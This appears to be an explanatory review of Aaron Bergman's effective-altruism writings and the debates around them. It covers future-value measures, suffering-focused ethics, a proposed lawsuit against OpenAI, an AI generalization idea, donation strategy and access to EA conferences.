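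*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, will achieve 10% of the value it could. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of extinction would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points.

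MacAskill used the measure again in *Will MacAskill on how we survive the 'intelligence explosion'*, an 80,000 Hours episode released on 22 April 2026. He recommended aiming for "viatopia", which he defined as a state on track for a future at least 90% as good as the best we could have. Wiblin, the host, described it as a way station from which society can steer itself towards something truly good.

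Bergman replied in a quick take, evidently soon afterwards. He imagined that people in 100 years judge their world to be 50% as good as the best possible one. They then discover that there had been a 10^−1,000,000 chance of an outcome five times better than the supposed best. If their world is worth 50, the best possible value rises from 100 to 500, and their score falls from 50% to 10%. Yet the new outcome adds at most 500 × 10^−1,000,000 to the future's expected value as calculated beforehand, which is practically nothing.

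Bergman was not sure that this mattered. He thought it might be only a problem of "vibes", since 50% and 10% sound very different even when nothing important has changed. But it can also distort comparisons like the one in *Better Futures*. If the best outcome becomes five times better, the 10% in that example becomes 2%. Preventing extinction is then worth 0.4% of the best future, and perfecting the surviving futures is worth 78.4%. The second gain rises from 36 to 196 times the first, purely because of an outcome that will almost certainly never happen. The value of any given project is unchanged, so the error arises only when people compare complete solutions that nobody can deliver.

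He suggested replacing the best possible future with the 99.9th percentile, the value that only one future in 1,000 would exceed. An outcome with a probability of 10^−1,000,000 would barely affect it. He admitted that the cut-off is arbitrary, but guessed that people already ignore the most extreme possibilities when they use the measure. Another drawback is that Bergman's measure could leave out a near-best future altogether if its chance is below one in 1,000, and a society with dismal prospects could then score well by doing slightly better than expected. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the authors' own summary of the *Better Futures* essay "No Easy Eutopia", argues that a near-best future is very unlikely unless people try hard to work out what is best and bring it about.

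In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the series' authors conceded a similar problem of tone. Describing a future as worth a tiny fraction of the best one makes it sound barren or neutral, though it need not be either.

### Preventing extreme suffering first

Bergman puts preventing the worst suffering before any gain in happiness, so a single percentage cannot express his ethical view. In his October 2025 essay, he applies this view to strong longtermism. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Hilary Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, defines strong longtermism as the claim that in many situations the long-run effects of our actions matter most. Bergman accepts Greaves and MacAskill's focus on the far future, but thinks longtermists should mainly ask whether future lives will contain suffering too severe for happiness to offset, or nearly so.

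This changes which futures look attractive. Suppose one future has 10 billion people, of whom one in 10,000 suffers beyond that point, and another has 10 trillion people, of whom one in a million does. The second is 100 times safer for each person, but it has 10 million victims, compared with one million in the first. On Bergman's view, the first future is better, however happy everyone else in the second might be. He therefore urges extreme caution about actions that could create vast populations. He also suggests spending more on preventing extreme suffering, being more careful about creating beings that can suffer, and taking s-risks seriously. He only sketches these proposals in the essay, and writes that working them out could take dozens to thousands of pages.

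Standard longtermists can partly agree with Bergman. Wiblin and Harris report MacAskill's view that the more risk-averse altruists are, the more they should care about reducing the chance of terrible futures. But risk aversion still allows a large enough benefit to justify some chance of disaster, which Bergman's view does not.

He applies this even to a one-in-a-trillion chance. Reversing the multiplication in Karnofsky's argument, he argues that a life that is blissful except for a 10^−10 chance of lifelong torture is worth creating only if 10^10 blissful lives would justify one actual lifetime of torture, and he thinks they would not. He says he tried and failed to talk himself out of this conclusion, and that he still feels inclined to round such chances down to zero. He adds that under some theories of physics, including the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a small probability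 corresponds to suffering that really happens somewhere.

The multiplication is sound for anyone who uses expected values, but the result is hard to act on because almost any action might slightly change the chance of extreme suffering somewhere. Thornley pointed out that someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream would first have to work out which flavour minimises expected extreme suffering, and could consider taste only if the two were exactly equal. Another commenter suggested letting happiness decide when our probabilities are too vague to say which option carries more risk. That would make the view usable, but Bergman's priority on extreme suffering would then settle far fewer decisions about the distant future, where probabilities are vaguest.

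### The objection that the view favours ending the world

If no amount of happiness can justify extreme suffering, and any future with people in it risks such suffering, a painless end to all life seems better than even a very good future. Bergman replies that standard utilitarians would also choose that end over a future that was bad overall. Almost everyone would choose it if the only alternative were 1,000 people being tortured forever, with no happiness anywhere.

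He also gives several reasons why his view does not recommend trying to end the world:

- **Moral uncertainty:** He is not certain of his view, and there may be moral constraints that he has missed.
- **Cooperation:** He thinks people with different values should compromise, even when each believes the others are mistaken.
- **Impossibility:** Nobody can end all suffering. Human extinction would leave wild animals, and if all life on Earth died, it could evolve again. An AI takeover would leave another agent in control, plausibly a morally worse one, and there might be digital minds that could suffer.
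- **Irreversibility:** If several people can each take a permanent step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is the likeliest to act. Such steps therefore need a much higher standard of proof and wide agreement.

Bergman admits the point about impossibility is "suspiciously convenient", but it is a good answer to anyone who thinks his ethics makes human extinction a sensible goal. It also gives him a reason to oppose an AI takeover.

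Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, agreed that ending the world is not a real option for people today and that it would be better than some futures. He objected to what the view implies in principle. It implies that a painless end would be better than any realistic future, even a broadly utopian one, and that a single victim of extreme suffering is enough reason to regret that anything ever existed. Chappell compared this to a theory on which killing him in his sleep would do him no harm, which he argued would be a wrong theory even if he were invincible.

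Chappell also doubted that moral uncertainty could help Bergman. If Bergman thinks his view is more likely than not, ordinary happiness will hardly outweigh a harm that he believes nothing can compensate for. Bergman said he had no answer yet and quoted his 2022 argument for bargaining. Chappell agreed that bargaining was better than averaging, but replied that the theory with more than half of a person's confidence would win on a question like this, because the world either continues or ends and can't be split between two theories as money can. Bergman's later doubts about whether any suffering is impossible to offset may therefore help him more than bargaining does.

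Bergman granted that preferring annihilation to a near-utopia is counterintuitive, but did not consider this overwhelming evidence against his view. He asked whether it would still seem absurd if everyone, after long reflection, agreed that an end was desirable. Chappell answered with two societies that both have a bright but imperfect future ahead of them. One wants that future and the other would rather not exist. In each case, either humanity continues or a black hole painlessly swallows the Earth. He ranked the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

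1. Humanity continues and wants to.
2. Humanity continues, through an accident, although people had wanted it to end.
3. Humanity ends and wanted to.
4. Humanity ends but wanted to continue.

Chappell thought we should have almost no confidence in any theory on which either ending is better than the first outcome. His cases answer Bergman's question well, because they show that agreement can make an ending less bad without making it good. They will not persuade someone who already believes that the victims in the bright future outweigh everything else in it.

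Bergman was more willing to accept that one victim could make a world bad, and said that standard utilitarians must accept this too if the suffering is great enough. Chappell replied that on the standard view enough happiness elsewhere could always make such a world good overall, whereas on Bergman's view no amount could. Bergman's comparison with standard utilitarians does not remove this difference.

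Chappell suggested looking for a theory in which benefits can compensate for severe harms when the alternative is that nobody exists, but extra benefits beyond some level cannot justify further severe harms. He was not sure such a theory could work. Bergman thought it promising as a compromise between people with different values, but unlikely to be the truth about ethics.

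## AI risk, donations and who gets into the EA community

Bergman has often told other effective altruists what to do with their money and institutions. He called for a lawsuit in his highest-scoring quick take, which received 173 points.

### The call to sue OpenAI

On 25 September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to turn its core business into a for-profit corporation that its non-profit board would no longer control. Nine days later, Bergman urged Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of EA causes, to sue.

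Any grounds for a suit would have come from an old grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member.

Bergman thought the case for suing was "hugely overdetermined". A suit might stop or delay the restructuring and make life "appropriately hard for Sam Altman", OpenAI's chief executive. It might end in a settlement large enough to do a huge amount of good. It would also show that nobody can take advantage of EA funders unchallenged. A reader, Chris Leong, added that a settlement could include safety conditions.

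These are benefits of suing rather than legal arguments, and Bergman did not offer a legal case when another reader asked for one. He had also named Effective Ventures as a possible plaintiff, and a third reader suggested that he meant Good Ventures. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* does list the grant. However, a donor who gives money for general support, as the title describes, has fewer conditions to enforce than one who pays for a particular project.

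The commenter Ebenezer Dukakis made the most ambitious case for suing, and thought it conceivable that a suit could delay advanced AI by ten years or more. OpenAI's latest investors had put in $6.6 billion, which would reportedly turn into debt at 9% interest if the company did not convert within two years. If a suit blocked the conversion, OpenAI might run short of money and stop training new models, and investors might then lose faith in AI companies generally. The delay depends on every one of these steps happening, and Dukakis noted that Altman might start a new company and hire OpenAI's staff.

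Six weeks after his first post, Bergman reported that page 91 of a new filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI mentioned the idea. *First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) included claims of self-dealing, breach of fiduciary duty and racketeering. A commenter, Jason, doubted that Musk would get more than money damages. A court would have to consider innocent employees and investors, and whether Musk had waited too long, before granting anything broader. Jason also doubted the fraud claims, since OpenAI's leaders might have changed course only after Musk had given most of his money. Running up credit card bills that you never mean to pay is fraud, but deciding later not to pay them is generally just a breach of contract.

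The restructuring went through in a different form in October 2025. The original plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that under the final version, a non-profit foundation controls the business, which is now a public benefit corporation. But the company removed its caps on investors' profits, as *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions won by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The most important is that directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders when they decide on safety and security. The campaign still considers the outcome contrary to that mission, but much better than the first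 proposal. State officials had the power to press for changes, so Bergman's first aim was partly met without a suit from Open Philanthropy.

Musk's suit against OpenAI failed in May 2026, when a jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The limit was three years (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

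Open Philanthropy might have met the same obstacle. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, while the grant was still running, so in a 2024 suit Open Philanthropy would probably have had to argue that the new plan was a separate wrong. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk's $38 million came without conditions, and they could have argued the same about a general-support grant. Bergman may have been right that a suit was worth exploring, but he had not shown that Open Philanthropy had a case.

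His complaint that OpenAI took advantage of EA is also open to dispute. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to take part but was relaxed about whether it did. By this account, the grant bought Open Philanthropy a seat on the board, and OpenAI would have existed without the money.

### Training AI to generalize

Two years earlier, Bergman had proposed a technical approach to AI safety. An AI system can do well on material like its training data but fail on unfamiliar material, which researchers call a failure to generalize out of distribution. This worries them because nobody can train a powerful system on every situation it will meet. In *Aaron Bergman's Shortform*, Bergman asked whether training could target generalization itself. He had found nothing on the question after a few minutes of searching and wanted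 to write the idea down before he forgot it.

He expanded it in *Half-baked alignment idea*, published in June 2022, when GPT-3 was his example of a language model. The procedure has several levels:

1. Train a model to predict the next word using only simple English, such as writing for schoolchildren.
2. Test it many times on advanced English without letting it learn between tests, then give it one overall score for how well it generalized.
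3. Do the same in French, Korean, Arabic and other languages. If the method works, the model should eventually handle advanced Hindi after seeing only simple Hindi.
4. Treat all of this as a single round of training, and repeat it with other skills, such as beating strong opponents at games after practising against weak ones.

Bergman hoped that a model trained this way could learn from simple Python code to do advanced programming tasks. He imagined separate sets of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each level. Training on simple English would change only the lowest set, and the score for generalizing would change only the set above it. He accepted that such training could not produce knowledge missing from the data. For example, a model trained only on English could not write Mandarin, because English text doesn't show what the characters mean.

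One reviewer asked whether Bergman's proposal was just ordinary training on a harder task with fewer, larger updates. Bergman replied that the separate parameters made it different. Another reader compared it to meta-learning, in which a model learns how to learn new tasks quickly, and objected that it "kicks the problem up a level", because the model might generalize across the kinds of change it had seen in training but still fail on a new kind. Bergman answered that his two types of training would work against each other, so the model would give up some skill at its narrow task to generalize. But he accepted the objection about new kinds of change and had no idea how serious it was.

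That objection is strong. Another is that every test in the proposal measures skill. A model that got better at applying its skills in new situations would be more capable, but it might still pursue the wrong goal there. Bergman had no results, since his experience of machine learning stopped at linear regression, and he asked readers who knew Python to try the idea.

His later suggestions about AI safety were more practical. In March 2024 he proposed setting up tables at universities with laptops running Claude Pro, so that students could test it on hard questions from their coursework. He thought most of them had seen only weaker models. A commenter worried that this would mainly build hype for AI.

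### Investing for the world's poorest people

Bergman also worries that EA loses opportunities by treating AI as a cause only for longtermists. His June 2023 suggestion that donors invest on behalf of the world's poorest leaves out the far future and considers only people alive now and those born while the economy still grows by less than 4% a year. The money would come from large programmes like those GiveWell recommends and might go into technology shares. He thought donors could end up waiting less than a year before spending it.

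He contrasted the global poor with middle-class Westerners, who might own a little of the S&P 500. People without shares would depend on governments to redistribute the wealth or let more people migrate, so he suggested that Open Philanthropy could hold shares for them.

The commenter MHR answered that donors should first keep people alive until AI arrives. This assumes that survivors will share in the gains from AI, which Bergman doubted. If Bergman is right, a person whose life a malaria net saves today may stay poor in a much richer world, and somebody will need money to help them. This could justify investing part of the budget, particularly money that would otherwise go to raising incomes instead of preventing deaths. Bergman did not give a split, a rate of return or a probability that AI would arrive in time. He suggested that Open Philanthropy's global health staff look for AI-related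 projects that could help people and animals within a few decades, which does not depend on delaying donations.

### Small grants and large ones

In December 2023 Bergman compared the grants made by several of the EA Funds, which pool donations and pass them on to projects. The Animal Welfare Fund pays for work to help animals, the Long-Term Future Fund for work on AI and other long-term risks, and the Infrastructure Fund for building the EA community. He was struck by how few small grants the Animal Welfare Fund made.

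| Fund | Grants | Under $10,000 | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare Fund | 250 | 9 (3.6%) | $24,250 | $50,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 429 | 132 (30.8%) | $7,700 | $23,544 |
| Infrastructure Fund | 454 | 163 (35.9%) | $5,802 | $15,319 |

Charles Dillon, a commenter, said this was unsurprising because the Animal Welfare Fund mostly supports organisations, while the other two funds often pay individuals to learn new skills or run outreach. Jason added that animal welfare has strong organisations short of money, so it is hard to justify paying for someone's training instead. "Upskill" or a variant appeared 15 times in the list of small grants, and "part-time" 21 times.

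Bergman objected that a shortage of money should make all the grants smaller rather than eliminate the small ones. Dillon's answer, which Bergman accepted, was that each fund's total combines grants for different purposes, such as training, events and running costs. A fund that drops training and events loses most of its small grants, so its typical grant looks larger.

Another commenter, Michael St Jules, noted that animal advocates usually earn less than AI safety researchers, many of whom live in the expensive San Francisco Bay Area, and that the Animal Welfare Fund often supports work in poorer countries. But lower pay should lead to more small grants, so it makes the fund's shortage of them harder to explain. Dillon's account fits the figures better, though it doesn't settle whether the fund was right to make so few small grants. How many good small projects applied can't be determined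 from the data.

### Whether donors follow EA principles

Bergman made a broader complaint in August 2024. A survey had asked EA Forum users how far they trusted one another to be "genuinely interested in making the world better using EA principles", and he wrote that his own trust had fallen quite a bit over the past year. He thought few donors gave most of their money to what they themselves would consider the best use of an extra dollar. He similarly criticized Open Philanthropy for still giving most of its money to human health and development, and linked to an argument that most of its spending on near-term causes should go to animals.

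He then clarified that he meant people who think, in effect, that EA principles favour one charity but give to another, not people who honestly disagree about what works best. A commenter called JWS replied that there might be almost no such people, and asked for examples. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, seemed to JWS to believe sincerely in worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several moral outlooks instead of backing only the most likely one. Open Philanthropy's staff also appeared to give animals less moral weight than Bergman's side did.

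Jason thought it harsh to treat the way other people give as a sign of insincerity, and he defended splitting donations. If donors who each support five organisations all switch to supporting one each, the average organisation loses 80% of its donors, even if its income stays the same. It then depends on fewer people, any of whom might stop giving. Splitting donations can also be a way to defer to the community's judgement, since a charity that many people rank highly may be a good choice even if nobody ranks it first.

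Bergman conceded that sending money where you think it does the most good might be less of a shared EA principle than he had assumed, and he accepted JWS's distinction between the best thing to do on a simple calculation and the right thing to do overall. He said he had never doubted that donors wanted to make the world better, only that they were using EA principles to do it. JWS still thought Bergman had given no evidence that people were ignoring their own conclusions.

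JWS made the stronger case in this exchange. Bergman's case against Open Philanthropy also fits poorly with his own answer to moral uncertainty, which treats rival theories as bargaining parties that each control a share of a person's resources. That is close to worldview diversification. He can consistently argue that animals deserve a larger share, but as JWS said, that is a disagreement about what EA principles recommend.

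### Fundraisers and small donors

Bergman has tried to raise that share. At the end of 2024 he, MHR, Laura Duffy and another friend ran a fundraiser for the Animal Welfare Fund on Twitter and Bluesky. On the last day, 3 January 2025, he promised to turn his bedroom into an "EA paradise", with charts on the walls, a bed net and a shrine, if people gave another $3,000. He asked people to give only if they had no better use for the money.

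The group raised money for farmed animals again in late 2025, and interviewed Will MacAskill to promote the appeal. In *New interview with Will MacAskill* (2025), MacAskill said that individual giving still matters when very rich donors appear, because individuals can fund many things that those donors can't. He attributed EA's early emphasis on global health partly to a founder effect, since he and some others had come to the movement through global health, and said he would like animal welfare to become more prominent.

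Bergman returned to the question in 2026, when it looked as though Anthropic might sell shares to the public, which would create a new group of rich donors. He argued that small donors should act more like grantmakers. You know about your Twitter follower who could do something great with $1,000, while an Anthropic billionaire doesn't and has no time to find out. He concluded that taking a highly paid job in order to donate, for instance at the trading firm Jane Street, should look a little less attractive than before, though still good. He thought keeping a couple of thousand dollars ready for one-off opportunities should look better.

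This argument is more useful than his complaint about donors because it gives people with little money something to do that a large funder can't. One weakness is that a donor who funds acquaintances will mostly find people who already have connections, and may overrate a friend's project. How well the method works therefore depends on who gets to know whom, a subject Bergman had been writing about for years.

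### Colleges and conferences

Bergman's *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools* (2022) began with admissions records from his own high school. He looked at students who applied between 2018 and 2021 and scored at least 1560 on the SAT or 35 on the ACT, which is around the 99.5th percentile on these American admissions tests. Of the five colleges he checked (Harvard, Princeton, Yale, MIT and Stanford), Yale accepted the largest share, 24%.

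If each college decided independently, a student who applied to all five would have a 57.6% chance of at least one offer. But colleges look for similar things, so rejection by one makes rejection by the others more likely. If they all wanted the same students, the chance would be only 24%. Bergman guessed it was about 35%. He then compared national scores and found that the best students at many colleges look alike. At about 50 colleges, at least a quarter of students matched or beat the median score at Harvard and Princeton.

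He called recruiting less at famous universities a "non-crazy" conclusion to draw, though he did not argue for it. Several readers objected that he had used the wrong probability. A recruiter choosing between two campuses needs to know the share of very able students at each, which is still higher at the famous ones. Bergman's figures matter more for deciding whether to spend money on campus groups or on online outreach and conferences that anyone can apply to. They also matter for estimating the total number of very able students at a university. One reader pointed out that the University of Texas at Austin has ten times as many students as Rice, a more selective university in the same state.

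Another reader argued that SAT scores miss the very top of the range. Of about 40 people the reader knew who had reached Olympiad training camps or research contest finals, all but one or two were at top-ten schools. Two other readers looked up where exceptional people had studied as undergraduates. Six of the last 32 winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, had attended a top-ten American university, as had 19 of 97 founders of companies worth over $10 billion.

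Bergman conceded that this seemed to conflict with his own evidence, but noted that a Stanford degree might help someone succeed. The two findings are compatible, since ten universities produced nearly a fifth of each group, a large share for so few places, while four-fifths studied elsewhere. The essay gives good reason not to dismiss applicants for attending an ordinary college, but weaker reason to move campus recruiting away from elite ones.

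Bergman has applied similar reasoning to EA Global, writing in September 2023 that the conferences should accept more people because he found it hard to believe that the next person in line would do harm. Daniel Filan replied that each attendee cost the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the events, a few hundred dollars. Bergman had no good response until November 2024, when he learned that the Boston conference had offered a ticket covering the full cost, reportedly $1,000. He was then more confident, though still less than 80% sure, that admitting rejected applicants willing to pay that price would be good.

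His main argument was that many people need some way in before they move from agreeing with EA to doing anything ambitious about it. For some that is a lively student group at an elite college, and for others it could be a conference. If the conference mainly accepts people who already have achievements and connections in EA, those without them can't get started. Bergman has since written that EA does have inner circles, citing access to the offices of Constellation, an AI safety research centre, as an example. He didn't say whether this was good or bad overall.

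He had in mind one rejected applicant who had gone to a non-elite college, had an ordinary middle-class career, gave away 10% of their income and had never attended. He admitted that a single case is little evidence and the organisers knew more than he did. He was proposing perhaps 25% more attendees, and suspected that the extra ones would save the organisers money. If the average cost per attendee is $1,000 but adding one more person costs only $400, someone who pays the full $1,000 for a ticket contributes $600 towards the event's other costs.

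One commenter, harfe, asked whether the applicant had tried EAGx, a series of smaller conferences with lower admission standards, one of which takes place online. This is the best objection, because the way in that Bergman wanted may already exist. Nick Laing added that giving away 10% is rare, so even Bergman's example was not a low bar. Jason noted that charging more could make the events less fair and accessible, since willingness to pay also depends on having the money. He suggested admitting each borderline applicant only once. That would limit any dilution of the event and still fit Bergman's argument, since applicants would need this way in only for their first event.
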